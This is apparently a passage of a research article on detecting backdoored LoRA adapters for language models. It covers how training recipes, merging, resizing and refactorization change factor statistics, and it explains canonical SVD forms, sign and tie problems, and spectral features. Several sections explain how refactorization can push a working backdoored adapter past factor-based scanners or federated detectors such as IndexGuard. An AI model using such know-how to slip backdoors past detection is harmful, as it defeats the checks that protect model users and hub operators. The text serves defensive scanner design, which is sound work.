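Gradient flow is an idealization, and real training departs from it in several ways. Finite steps do the least damage. In one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the terms proportional to η cancel as before, and BᵀB − AAᵀ changes only by

η²(AGᵀGAᵀ − BᵀGGᵀB)

Halving the learning rate cuts this error to a quarter per step, or to about half over a run that needs twice as many steps. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a matrix factorization keeps the two factors approximately balanced if the step size shrinks suitably. In their experiment, the ratio of the two norms stayed constant although no term in the loss enforced it.

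Weight decay, which pulls every stored number towards zero, removes the imbalance between the factors. If the pull has strength λ, gradient flow gives

BᵀB − AAᵀ = −e^(−2λt) A₀A₀ᵀ

The difference shrinks over time, so the two norms approach each other. *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (2025) studies this effect in deeper networks. The effect can be tiny in a short training run. Lelle trained for 200 steps with a weight decay of 0.01 and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, which shrinks the difference by only about 0.04%. A run a hundred times as long would shrink it by about 4%.

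Separate learning rates for the two factors change the law without destroying it. If B learns at rate η_B and A at rate η_A, gradient flow conserves BᵀB/η_B − AAᵀ/η_A. Starting from B = 0, this gives

‖B‖² = (η_B/η_A)(‖A‖² − ‖A₀‖²)

The LoRA+ example in Hugging Face's LoRA guide sets B's learning rate to 16 times A's, which raises the ceiling on ‖B‖/‖A‖ from 1 to 4. Two adapters without backdoors, trained for the same task, could therefore have quite different ratios if only one was trained with LoRA+.

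The law does not hold under Adam, the optimizer that most people use for adapters. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so BᵀḂ and ȦAᵀ are no longer equal. *LoRA Done RITE* analyses a simplified Adam without momentum, in which every entry with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount at each step and only the direction depends on the gradient. Full Adam also uses momentum, which averages recent gradients. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) shows that momentum alone changes the conserved quantities of linear networks, making them depend on how fast the weights are moving. An adapter file contains only the final weights, so it cannot be used to check the law.

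The one-number module shows how much the recipe matters. Each of these runs starts from b = 0 and a = 1 and ends with the same update, ba = 2:

| Training rule | Final b | Final a | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Adam | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Gradient flow | 1.25 | 1.60 | 0.78 |
| Gradient flow with weight decay, once the factors have balanced | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Gradient flow with b learning 16 times as fast as a | 1.82 | 1.10 | 1.66 |

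All four modules behave identically, yet the ratio more than triples from the first row to the last. A threshold fitted to adapters from one recipe could easily misclassify adapters from another.

The ratio ‖B‖/‖A‖ also depends on the initialization. PiSSA gives each factor the square root of the singular values it takes from the base matrix, so BᵀB − AAᵀ starts at zero. Gradient flow keeps it at zero, so the ratio stays at 1 however long training lasts and does not indicate training strength.

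For standard adapters trained with Adam, the ratio may be little more than an indirect measurement of ‖BA‖. *LoRA Done RITE* found that conventional optimizers change B substantially while A barely moves. The rows of a random A₀ are almost at right angles and almost equally long, so if A stays close to A₀, then ‖BA‖ ≈ ‖B‖·‖A₀‖/√r and

‖B‖/‖A‖ ≈ √r · ‖BA‖/‖A₀‖²

When the rank and the type of random initialization are fixed, log(‖B‖/‖A‖) is approximately the logarithm of the update's size plus a constant. Under the same approximation, the singular values of B are proportional to those of BA, so the leading share of B can also work on fresh adapters. A scanner could avoid this approximation by measuring BA directly. In Lelle's main test, the average size of BA separated the two groups better than the norm ratio did.

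### Ordinary tools that refactorize adapters

Merging is a common way for an adapter to lose the factorization that training gave it, even when no one is trying to mislead a scanner. PEFT's add_weighted_adapter function combines several adapters into one, and Hugging Face's *Model merging* explains that users choose the method with the combination_type setting. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, the "svd" method multiplies out each adapter's factors, adds the weighted products, and takes a singular value decomposition of the sum to obtain a new B and A. The product of the new factors equals that sum, up to any loss from cutting the rank, but the factors no longer have the conserved matrix that training left behind. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* documents an equivalent method in another library under the name lora_delta_w_svd.

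The "cat" method places the B matrices side by side and stacks the A matrices, which preserves the weighted sum of the updates exactly at a higher rank. Hugging Face recommends trying it first. The "linear" method adds the B matrices and the A matrices separately, and its result is not the sum of the updates:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

*LoRA Merging with SVD* finds that the last two terms interfere with the adapters and reduce performance. These terms also make the merged result depend on the factorization, so this problem affects ordinary adapter software as well as scanners. For example, an adapter and its sign-flipped copy behave identically, so merging them should change nothing, but averaging their factors gives B = 0 and A = 0.

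Resizing an adapter also gives it new factors. *model tools*, a documentation page for a collection of image-model training scripts, describes resize_lora.py, a program that lowers an adapter's rank without retraining. A user might reduce an adapter to rank 8 to save space. The program uses a singular value decomposition to find a lower-rank approximation of the weight matrices. If the adapter's update already has rank 8 or less, the approximation can reproduce it exactly, apart from rounding, and only the factors change.

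Some adapters never went through LoRA training. *Use MergeKit to Extract LoRA Adapters from any Fine-Tuned Model* (Gauthier-Caron, 2024) describes a tool that subtracts a base model's weights from those of a fully fine-tuned model and decomposes the difference into a PEFT-compatible adapter. *PHLoRA* (2025) does this with a truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps the r strongest channels and gives the best rank-r approximation of the difference. It then splits each singular value evenly between B and A, so that each gets a factor of its square root.

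Each tool divides the singular values between B and A by convention, but that choice determines every norm-based statistic of the factors. The update in the running example has singular values 2√2 and √2. Putting both in B gives ‖B‖ = 3.16 and ‖A‖ = 1.41, so the log-ratio is 0.80. Putting both in A swaps the norms and gives −0.80. The square-root split gives both factors a norm of 2.06 and a log-ratio of 0. The leading share of B is 0.67, 0.50 and 0.59 for these three splits, respectively.

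With the square-root split, the log-ratio is 0 in every module, regardless of the update's size. Gradient flow from B = 0 always gives a negative log-ratio, which moves closer to 0 as training continues. If a scanner fitted to adapters trained this way associated higher ratios with backdoors, the direction Lelle measured, it would score every adapter extracted with PHLoRA above every adapter in its training set, even if the extracted adapter did almost nothing.

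Scanners that rely on raw factor statistics can therefore flag clean adapters as well as miss backdoored ones. A miss can also happen without anyone trying to evade the scanner, since a routine merge or resize can move a working backdoored adapter into the range that the scanner classifies as clean. It is hard to know how often either error occurs on public hubs, because an adapter's files need not record which tool wrote them.

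### IndexGuard and the positions of factor entries

*INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) describes a detector based on the positions of the factor entries that change most. It is meant for federated learning, in which several organizations, called clients, each train a shared adapter on their own private data, and a server combines the changes. To protect privacy, the server receives only the combined result, so it cannot measure the size or spectrum of any one client's update. IndexGuard instead uses a list of positions from each client.

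At the start of a round, every client receives the same factors. Each client trains them on its own data, subtracts the factors it received, and flattens the differences for the query and value modules into one list. It then reports the positions of the K largest absolute changes. These positions refer to entries in the stored B and A matrices, not the product BA.

For each pair of clients, the server calculates the fraction of positions that their lists share, then groups clients with similar lists. Apart from the largest group, it flags any group whose members' lists are unusually similar. The reasoning is that honest clients have varied data, while attackers who train the same trigger tend to change the same entries. In one example with 30 clients, the nine attackers' lists overlapped with one another by 28% to 41% and with honest clients' lists by 20% to 29%. Honest clients' lists overlapped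 with one another by 24% to 33%. Across ten combinations of dataset and trigger, with six attackers among 30 clients, AUROC ranged from 0.98 to 1.00.

Refactorization can completely change such a list. In the running example, the shear moves the largest entry from A to B. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge that BA has equivalent factorizations, but argue that IndexGuard works on the particular factors that the server distributes. This is a good answer for clients that follow the protocol, which fixes the factorization the detector depends on. These clients start from the same pair and train with the same kind of adapter, so a given position has the same meaning for all of them.

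Dogani and colleagues also prove that the lists stay the same if every recorded change grows by the same or nearly the same factor. That proof does not cover even the simplest refactorization, which is rescaling. Rescaling by 10 enlarges the entries of B and shrinks those of A, so entries of B can displace entries of A from the list. The paper's high scores for LoRA+, AdaLoRA and DoRA do not show whether the method still works after refactorization, because all the clients in a run used the same adapter type.

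Uploaders to a public hub train their adapters from different random seeds, so a given position usually doesn't mean the same thing in two adapters. Comparing adapters position by position would be largely pointless even if nobody had refactorized them.

A federated server can also change what a position refers to between rounds. Dogani and colleagues describe averaging B and A separately as fragile, because the factorization is not unique, and mention servers that instead average the updates BA and split the result into new factors. Every client receives the same new pair, so lists from one round can be compared with each other, but not with lists from the previous round, which refer to entries of a different pair of matrices.

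## Computing one standard form for every adapter

A scanner can avoid depending on the factorization by converting every adapter to a canonical form before measuring anything. A fixed rule picks one such form for all factor pairs with the same update. The multiplied-out update could serve as this form, but it has 16.8 million entries for a 4096 × 4096 module. Its singular value decomposition holds the same information in about as many numbers as the two factors: r strengths, r output directions and r input directions. Han and colleagues compute this decomposition from B and A without forming the update.

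### From two factors to one decomposition

The method relies on the thin QR decomposition, which writes a tall matrix with r columns as a product QR. The columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and R is an r × r matrix with zeros below its diagonal. One way to compute it is to take the columns in order, subtract from each the part that lies along the earlier ones, and rescale what is left to length 1. R records the amounts, so multiplying Q by R restores the original columns. The whole procedure has six steps:

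1. Convert B and A to at least 32-bit precision and multiply B by the scaling constant from the configuration file.
2. Compute the thin QR decompositions B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
3. Multiply the two small matrices to get the core matrix C = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is r × r.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition C = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
5. Map the singular vectors back to full size: U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂.
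6. Put the channels in descending order of strength and choose a sign for each by a fixed rule.

Substituting the decompositions into the product shows why this works:

ΔW = Q_B R_B R_Aᵀ Q_Aᵀ = Q_B C Q_Aᵀ = (Q_B Û) Σ (Q_A V̂)ᵀ = UΣVᵀ

Multiplying by Q_B moves a vector from r dimensions into d_out dimensions without changing lengths or angles, so the columns of U still have length 1 and are still at right angles to each other. The same is true of V, so UΣVᵀ is a singular value decomposition of the update.

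A scanner that needs only the singular values can stop after step 4, because C has the same nonzero singular values as the update. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute their spectral statistics this way and credit the construction to a 2011 work by Halko and colleagues. *MORE* (2026), a method for combining many adapters, uses two thin singular value decompositions instead of the QR decompositions and gets a different small core with the same singular values.

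Here are the results for the two pairs in the running example, with a scaling constant of 1. Each bracket lists a matrix row by row.

| | Original pair | Sheared pair |
|---|---|---|
| R_B | √2·[[1, 0], [0, 1]] | √2·[[1, 3], [0, 1]] |
| R_A | [[2, 0], [0, 1]] | (1/√13)·[[13, −3], [0, 2]] |
| Core matrix C | [[2√2, 0], [0, √2]] | √(2/13)·[[4, 6], [−3, 2]] |
| Singular values | 2√2, √2 | 2√2, √2 |
| Output directions | (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 |
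| Input directions | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) |

The sheared pair's core matrix is easy to decompose by hand because its rows are at right angles: 4·(−3) + 6·2 = 0. The singular values of such a matrix are the lengths of its rows. The rows (4, 6) and (−3, 2) have lengths √52 and √13, and multiplying by √(2/13) gives √8 = 2√2 and √2. The core's first input direction is (2, 3)/√13. Q_A has the columns (2, −3, 0)/√13 and (3, 2, 0)/√13, so mapping this direction back gives

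(1/13)·[2·(2, −3, 0) + 3·(3, 2, 0)] = (1, 0, 0)

which matches the original pair.

The core matrix C differs between factorizations of the same update, so a classifier that read its entries would still depend on the factorization. Refactorization does not change the column space of B, but it changes which perpendicular directions the QR step picks inside that space, and this rotates or reflects C. The singular values do not change, and step 5 undoes the rotation or reflection for the singular directions.

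### Cost and accuracy

The six steps take on the order of (d_out + d_in)r² + r³ operations. The first term covers the QR decompositions and the mapping back, and the second covers the work on the core. For a 4096 × 4096 module at rank 16, this comes to 8192 · 256 + 4096, or about 2.1 million. Forming the update takes d_out · d_in · r operations, about 268 million, which is 128 times as many. Han and colleagues call that step prohibitive, but a modern processor gets through it quickly. Decomposing the full matrix afterwards is much worse, on the order of 4096³, or 69 billion operations. (All these counts leave out constant factors.)

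In Han and colleagues' timings, the direct decomposition took a median of 73 milliseconds per module and the QR route took 0.78 milliseconds. An adapter with 64 modules of that size would take 4.7 seconds with the direct method and 0.05 seconds with the QR route. For a hub with 200,000 such adapters, the direct method would take about 11 days and the QR route under three hours.

The two routes agreed closely in 32-bit arithmetic. The median gap was about 3 millionths for the singular values and 14 millionths for the reconstructed update. The directions, which are generally harder to compute accurately than the singular values, agreed a little less well, with an average worst-case cosine of about 0.99995, or an angle of roughly 0.6 degrees.

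### The sign of each channel

Negating both u_k and v_k leaves the channel σ_k u_k v_kᵀ unchanged, so a solver can return either version. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) proves that this is the only freedom in the singular vectors when the nonzero singular values are all different. Each channel's sign can be chosen independently, so a rank-16 module has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally valid decompositions.

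*How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes adapters that store only a few trained coefficients and recompute the singular vectors of the base weights at each load. The same PyTorch routine returned different signs for these vectors on different graphics cards. Results from two versions of the A100 card matched exactly, but between any two different card models, the signs differed for 6 to 13 of 84 singular vectors. With the signs aligned, the vectors matched to within 0.004. Such an adapter, trained on one card, could therefore produce a different update on another. The paper's remedy is to save V once and rebuild each u_k from Wv_k = σ_k u_k, so that the sign of u_k follows from that of v_k.

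A scanner receives adapters from strangers and has no saved V, so it needs a sign rule that depends only on the update. Han and colleagues apply a fixed convention but don't specify it in their paper. A common choice is the sign that makes the entry of u_k with the largest absolute value positive. This works well for the first channel of the running example, but the second has the output direction (1, −1, 0)/√2, whose two nonzero entries are equally large. A rounding error in the last digit then determines whether the rule returns (1, −1, 0)/√2 or (−1, 1, 0)/√2. These are a distance of 2 apart, the farthest two unit vectors can be, although the update has barely changed.

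*ISO* (2026) instead compares each vector with a reference. If u_k has a negative inner product with the reference vector, the method flips the signs of both u_k and v_k. The references are the singular vectors of a base model, and the vectors to be aligned come from fine-tuned versions of it, so the two are usually close and the sign is clear. Adapters from unknown sources have no such natural reference. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/64, so a small change to the adapter could often reverse its sign.

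### Why every sign rule jumps somewhere

Every sign rule must jump somewhere. Take an update σuvᵀ with one channel and rotate u and v smoothly through half a turn each. They end up as −u and −v, and the minus signs cancel, so the update is the same as at the start. The rule must therefore return the same pair at both points. But a rule that never jumps has to keep the sign it began with, since switching would move its result to the opposite pair. It would then end at the negative of its starting pair, which is a contradiction.

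In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) define a canonicalization as a function that maps every member of an orbit to the same member of that orbit. They prove, much more generally, that no continuous canonicalization exists for the rotations and reflections of d-dimensional space acting on n points when n > d ≥ 1. Sign flips are the case d = 1, with the n entries of a vector as the points. The absolute value is a continuous rule for a single number (n = 1), and sorting is one for a list of numbers whose order does not matter. The sorted singular values of an update therefore change continuously with the update, although the singular directions can jump.

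Dym and colleagues also prove that a discontinuous canonicalization makes some continuous classifiers discontinuous. Those classifiers would give very different scores to two nearly identical updates on either side of a jump in the canonicalization, though a classifier that ignored signs would not.

One of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much these jumps reduce accuracy. They turned images of handwritten digits into sets of 100 points and trained a small network to name the digit. The network got 25.5% right when it received the points in random order, and 85.6% when the points were sorted from left to right, a rule whose output jumps whenever two points swap places. Averaging over 25 orderings, with weights that change smoothly with the points, brought this to 88.7%. Sorting therefore raised accuracy by about 60 percentage points, and removing the jumps added about 3 more. Reordering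 points is a different symmetry from flipping signs, but a scanner's designer should probably still expect a sign rule with occasional jumps to work far better than raw factors.

### Doing without signs

A scanner can also use features that have the same value for both signs, such as the absolute values of the entries of u_k and v_k. However, these discard sign information that affects what the update does. Reversing the second channel of the running example, without reversing its partner direction, changes the update's rows from (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) to (2, −1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). The second input now has the opposite effect on each output, but the absolute values of the entries of u_k and v_k are unchanged. Singular values have the same weakness. *Learning on LoRAs* points out that negating B leaves them unchanged but can ruin the adapted model.

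The cure is to flip u_k and v_k together. For any function g, the sum

g(σ_k, u_k, v_k) + g(σ_k, −u_k, −v_k)

does not depend on the sign a solver chose, and it is continuous if g is. A suitable g loses nothing about the channel. The entries of u_k v_kᵀ, for instance, are the same for both signs and determine the pair up to its joint sign.

Sign-invariant networks can lose information when they must also ignore the order of a vector's entries, as when the entries stand for the nodes of a graph. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) proves this for SignNet, a network that ignores the signs of the eigenvectors it reads, by constructing two different matrices for which SignNet gives the same output. The result does not carry over to adapters, because a module's inputs and outputs have a fixed order.

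Averaging a classifier's score over all sign patterns works for any classifier, but a module at rank 16 has 65,536 of them. Dym and colleagues prove that, for a finite group such as this one, an equally weighted average over fewer patterns cannot preserve continuity. The proof applies when the inputs without self-symmetries form one connected set, as they do here. Treating each channel separately, as in the sum above, takes only 32 evaluations per module.

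### Equal and nearly equal singular values

When two singular values are equal, the update does not uniquely determine their individual directions. If C marks a group of channels with the same singular value, and U_C and V_C contain their directions, then replacing them with U_C Q and V_C Q for any orthogonal matrix Q gives another valid decomposition. This can change the individual directions but not the spaces they span. The sign-alignment procedure in *ISO* does not determine Q.

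Training hardly ever produces exactly equal singular values, but nearly equal ones cause almost as much trouble. For example, an update with rows (1.001, 0) and (0, 1) differs by at most 0.001 in any entry from one with rows (1, 0.001) and (0.001, 1). The singular directions of the first are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of the second are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, a rotation of 45 degrees. A direction moves by roughly the size of the change divided by the gap to the nearest other singular value, so the directions of channels with similar strengths are unstable. The singular values are much more stable, since none can move by more than the norm of the change. In this example, they go from 1.001 and 1 to 1.001 and 0.999.

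Projectors deal with ties by describing a whole subspace at once. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) feeds a network the orthogonal projector onto each eigenspace, which is the same for every basis of that space. For an update the corresponding matrices are U_C U_Cᵀ and V_C V_Cᵀ. They record which outputs and inputs a group of channels uses, but not which input direction goes to which output direction. The product U_C V_Cᵀ keeps that connection, and Q cancels in it as well:

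(U_C Q)(V_C Q)ᵀ = U_C QQᵀ V_Cᵀ = U_C V_Cᵀ

For a square module, each of these three matrices is as large as the full weight matrix. A scanner that only compares two adapters can avoid forming them, because the small matrix U₁ᵀU₂ already contains the overlap between the two output spaces. But grouping requires a threshold for how close two singular values must be to share a group, and the features change abruptly when a gap crosses that threshold.

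### Zero singular values and different ranks

If a channel has strength zero, its u and v can each be any unit vector at right angles to the corresponding vectors of the other channels, and either can change without the other. In practice, a solver returns a tiny number instead of zero, and rounding errors determine u and v.

In an untrained module, where B = 0, step 5 still produces input directions from the random A, so a classifier could base its output on the random initialization. Multiplying each direction by its singular value prevents this, because the product shrinks smoothly to zero as the singular value does. Dropping every channel whose singular value is below a small fraction of the largest also works, but a small change in the weights can then add or remove a channel near the cutoff.

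Adapters of different ranks have lists of singular values of different lengths. *Learning on LoRAs* fits these lists to a classifier with a fixed input size by padding short ones with zeros and truncating long ones. The padding is harmless, but truncation drops the smallest values, so two updates that differ only in their weaker channels can look the same to the classifier.

### Balanced factors

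A scanner or another program may need a standard form that still looks like an adapter. The square-root split that PHLoRA uses provides one:

B* = UΣ^½, A* = Σ^½Vᵀ

In the running example, B* has the columns (1.19, 1.19, 0) and (0.84, −0.84, 0), and A* has the rows (1.68, 0, 0) and (0, 1.19, 0). These factors are balanced, meaning that B*ᵀB* = A*A*ᵀ, and both products equal Σ. The factors already include the scaling constant, so a program that saves them as an adapter has to set α equal to r.

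When B and A have full rank, the balanced pair is a refactorization of the original. Here M is the diagonal matrix with entries 1.19 and 0.84. *MORE* gives a formula for the matrix that turns the original A into the balanced one, using a pseudo-inverse instead of the inverse when A has lower rank. Balanced factors have the same sign and tie problems as the singular vectors, but they shrink weak channels automatically because each direction is scaled by √σ.

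### Alignment to a template

Sorting channels and choosing signs is one way to fix a rotation. *Learning on LoRAs* tries another, orthogonal Procrustes alignment. It picks one adapter from the training set as a template, with factors B₀ and A₀, and rotates every other adapter to resemble it as closely as possible. The rotation is the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes

‖BQ − B₀‖² + ‖QᵀA − A₀‖²

This problem has the exact solution Q = PRᵀ, where P and R come from the singular value decomposition N = PSRᵀ of the r × r matrix N = BᵀB₀ + AA₀ᵀ. The amount of computation is of the same order as for the QR method.

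Alignment removes rotations and reflections for almost every adapter, but it does not remove rescaling or shears. For example, multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 makes the norm of B ten times as large, and no orthogonal Q can undo that, because orthogonal matrices preserve norms. The aligned factors therefore still depend on how the adapter's author split the update's size between B and A.

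Balancing the factors first closes the gap. Suppose two full-rank balanced pairs have the same update. Some M then connects them, and the claim is that M must be orthogonal. Write S for BᵀB, which equals AAᵀ. Since the second pair is balanced too,

MᵀSM = M⁻¹S(M⁻¹)ᵀ

Multiplying on the left by M and on the right by Mᵀ gives PSP = S, where P now stands for MMᵀ, so (S^½PS^½)² = S². A positive definite matrix has only one positive definite square root, so S^½PS^½ = S and P = I. M is therefore orthogonal, so alignment can remove it.

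Unlike sorting singular vectors, balancing followed by alignment never has to separate two channels of similar strength, so near-ties in the update don't cause jumps in the standard form. Jumps occur instead at adapters for which N has a singular value close to zero, where the best rotation is nearly undetermined. Dym and colleagues' theorem implies that no template can avoid all of these jumps, since a stacked pair has 8,192 columns, far more than the 16 dimensions that Q rotates.

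### Raw and standard-form targets in Prompt2Effect

*Prompt2Effect* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a standard form helps in practice. The paper describes a network with 1.3 billion weights that turns a description of a visual effect, such as a polar bear giving a massage, into an adapter for a video model. Its training examples were finished adapters for 70 effects. One version of the network was trained to reproduce the adapters' raw factors, and another was trained to reproduce the balanced factors B* and A*.

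With balanced targets, the error in the reconstructed update fell smoothly during training, but with raw targets it fluctuated and settled substantially higher. Yang and colleagues show this in training curves and give no final figure for the raw version, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The result makes sense for a network trained on squared error. A pair (B, A) and its negative (−B, −A) are equally good answers, but a network that cannot predict which one is the target minimizes its expected error by outputting their average, which is zero. Balanced targets remove most of this ambiguity, but Yang and colleagues describe the form as unique only up to sign and give no rule for choosing the sign. The evidence is indirect for scanners, which read an adapter and produce a score, but their training data contains the same arbitrary variation.

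### What rounding does to a refactorized adapter

Refactorization never changes the update in exact arithmetic, but rounding can change it in adapter files, which often store 16-bit numbers. The bfloat16 format keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, and float16 keeps about three. Most refactorizations change the update very little at this precision. For example, multiplying B by 1,000 and dividing A by 1,000 introduces a relative error of at most about 0.4% per entry in bfloat16, and rotations also introduce little error.

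Rounding can erase a channel when M is ill-conditioned, meaning that it stretches some directions far more than others. If M is the shear with rows (1, 1000) and (0, 1), then in the running example BM has the columns (1, 1, 0) and (1001, 999, 0), and M⁻¹A has the rows (2, −1000, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Near 1,000, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 4, so 1001 and 999 both become 1000. The product of the stored factors then has the rows (2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The second channel, of strength √2, is lost because it was present in BM only as a small difference between two large numbers, which rounding removed. Float16 can store these factors exactly, but it fails in the same way if the shear uses 10,000 instead of 1,000.

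No standard form can recover the lost channel. A scanner that reports different singular values for the two files is correct, because the rounded adapter behaves differently. Converting the stored numbers to 32 bits before the QR step only prevents further losses.

The choice of algorithm affects those further losses. The singular values of BA are also the square roots of the eigenvalues of BᵀB · AAᵀ, a product that takes little compute and needs no QR decomposition. But this method squares every singular value before taking the root. In 32-bit arithmetic, where relative rounding errors are around 6 in 100 million, any singular value below about 1/4000 of the largest can be lost to rounding error. The QR method avoids the squaring and, for reasonably conditioned factors, can resolve channels thousands of times weaker than that.

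## Choosing which properties of the update to measure

An invariant feature can still be uninformative. The top-left entry of each update, for example, does not depend on the factorization, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. A designer therefore has to decide how much of the update to keep. A classifier can learn from a few numbers per module even when only a few hundred labelled adapters exist, but those numbers may omit whatever distinguishes a backdoor. The table lists the usual choices, from least to most complete, for a 4096 × 4096 module at rank 16 whose outputs belong to 32 attention heads.

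| Features | Numbers per module | Extra requirements | What a backdoor must do to show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | 1 | None | Make the update unusually large or small |
| Spectrum summaries | 3 to 5 | None | Concentrate or spread the update's strength |
| Full spectrum | 16 | None | Change the pattern of strengths in some consistent way |
| Spectrum of each attention head | 512 | The layout of the heads | Act more strongly through some heads than others |
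| Singular directions | 131,072 | A rule for signs and ties, usually also the base weights | Read from or write to recognizable directions |
| Whole update | 16.8 million | More memory and more training adapters | Alter the weights in any consistent way |

The QR method needs little computation to find the singular values and directions, so for most of these features the most demanding step is training enough labelled adapters.

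### Total size

Lelle divides the Frobenius norm of each update by √(d_in · d_out). This gives the root-mean-square entry of the update and lets a scanner compare modules of different shapes. For the running example, this value is 3.16/3 = 1.05.

A scanner that relies on size works only if backdoor training produces updates of unusual size. Size separated Lelle's clean and backdoored adapters perfectly, but it worked poorly for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. On their three base models, the norm of a single module had an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61, the lowest of the five features they tested. Their clean adapters came from eight datasets, including arithmetic problems and film reviews, while Lelle had only four clean adapters. Ordinary variation in size probably hid more of the difference in the larger collection.

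Harmless training choices can change an update's size a good deal. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on sets of one to six images, with all other settings fixed. Larger sets gave smaller updates. They attribute this to the model overfitting small sets faster, which makes the update larger. A size threshold could therefore flag a hobbyist's adapter because it was trained on only two photographs.

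Size also reveals little about what an adapter learned. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained adapters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer in each of many pairs. Some adapters learned to favour harmful answers and others unhelpful ones. After the same number of training steps, the two groups had the same norms. In a pilot with six adapters, size features separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.275, worse than guessing, while features of the spectrum's shape reached 1.00. Six adapters are too few to trust either figure, but training length plausibly affects an update's size whatever the data.

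### Summaries of the spectrum

Spectrum summaries describe how an update divides its strength among its channels. The share of channel k is π_k = σ_k/(σ₁ + … + σ_r). In the running example, the singular values are 2√2 and √2, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3.

| Summary | Formula | Running example | One channel | r equal channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading share | σ₁/Σσ_k | 0.67 | 1 | 1/r |
| Entropy H | −Σπ_k ln π_k | 0.64 | 0 | ln r |
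| Effective rank | e^H | 1.89 | 1 | r |
| Stable rank | Σσ_k²/σ₁² | 1.25 | 1 | r |
| Participation ratio (a common definition) | (Σσ_k²)²/Σσ_k⁴ | 1.47 | 1 | r |

None of these depends on the update's total size, because multiplying the update by a constant multiplies every singular value by that constant, which then cancels. They are therefore correct even if a scanner does not apply the scaling constant from the configuration file. Empty channels do not affect them either, but dividing the entropy by ln r to put it on a scale from 0 to 1 would make it depend on the adapter's stored rank.

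The summaries can differ sharply. For an update with one channel of strength 10 and fifteen of strength 1, the stable rank is 1.15, which suggests a single channel, but the effective rank is about 10. The stable rank squares the strengths, so weak channels contribute little to it. Paul also measures σ₁²/Σσ_k², which is the reciprocal of the stable rank and adds no information.

A scanner built on these summaries works only if backdoors change how concentrated an update is. If a backdoor dominates the update, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect, the leading share should be high and the entropy low. In their tests, each of these features alone had an average AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.83, higher than that of the norm. They replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, because the direction of the difference can vary between base models. The scores therefore show that concentration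 can help detect backdoors, but not that backdoors always increase it.

Other causes can concentrate an update. Paul built some adapters without training by writing the difference between a model's activations on contrasting prompts into the factors, which produced updates close to rank 1. A classifier fitted to the size, shape and direction features of clean and DPO adapters gave every one of these adapters a lower suspicion score than every DPO adapter. Yet the constructed adapters had damaged the model so badly that it could no longer write coherent text. The classifier's clean examples came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it may have learned to distinguish training methods rather than harmful adapters from harmless ones.

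### The full spectrum

A scanner can also keep all r singular values. Salama and colleagues used spectra to estimate how many images an adapter was trained on. For each module, their method finds the known adapter with the most similar spectrum, then combines the results across modules by vote. On sets of one to six images, the average error was 0.36 images, against 0.43 when the method used only norms. On sets of up to 1,000 images, the errors were 42 and 69. The extra singular values helped much more when the range of set sizes was wide.

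Their best version also uses the spectra of A and B separately, which depend on the factorization. Using only the spectra of BA made the method invariant and lowered accuracy on sets of up to 50 images only slightly, from 86.1% to 85.0%.

The estimates were less robust to changes in training. Adding mirror images to the training data reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 59.7%. A backdoor scanner that reads spectra could have a similar problem if uploaders use training techniques missing from its examples.

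### What the spectrum leaves out

A rank-16 update of a 4096 × 4096 module has 130,816 degrees of freedom, but its spectrum contains only 16 nonzero singular values. Negating B leaves every singular value unchanged but reverses every correction. In the running example, the input (1, 1, 1) then gives (−3, −1, 0) instead of (3, 1, 0).

Rotating or reflecting the inputs or outputs also preserves the spectrum. For any orthogonal matrices P and Q, PΔWQ has the same singular values as ΔW. For example, swapping the first and third outputs of the running example gives an update with rows (0, 0, 0), (2, −1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), so the third output now receives the correction that the first received before. An adapter that strengthens a model's refusals and one that removes them could in principle have identical spectra.

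Kurtosis keeps some of the missing information. It measures how far a few extreme entries stand out from the rest:

K = mean((x − μ)⁴)/(mean((x − μ)²))²

Here x runs over the entries of the update and μ is their mean. Refactorization doesn't change any entry of the update, so it doesn't change the kurtosis, but rotating the outputs can. The running example has a kurtosis of 2.18. An orthogonal change of outputs can turn its two output directions into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which leaves 2√2 and √2 as the only nonzero entries. The spectrum stays the same, but the kurtosis rises to 4.50.

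Kurtosis depends on how the update is aligned with the model's coordinates. It was the best single feature that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found for Llama, with an average AUROC of 0.98, but not for their other two base models. Computing it requires all 16.8 million entries of the update, which a scanner can produce in blocks to save memory. Kurtosis does not change if the update is negated or its outputs are reordered.

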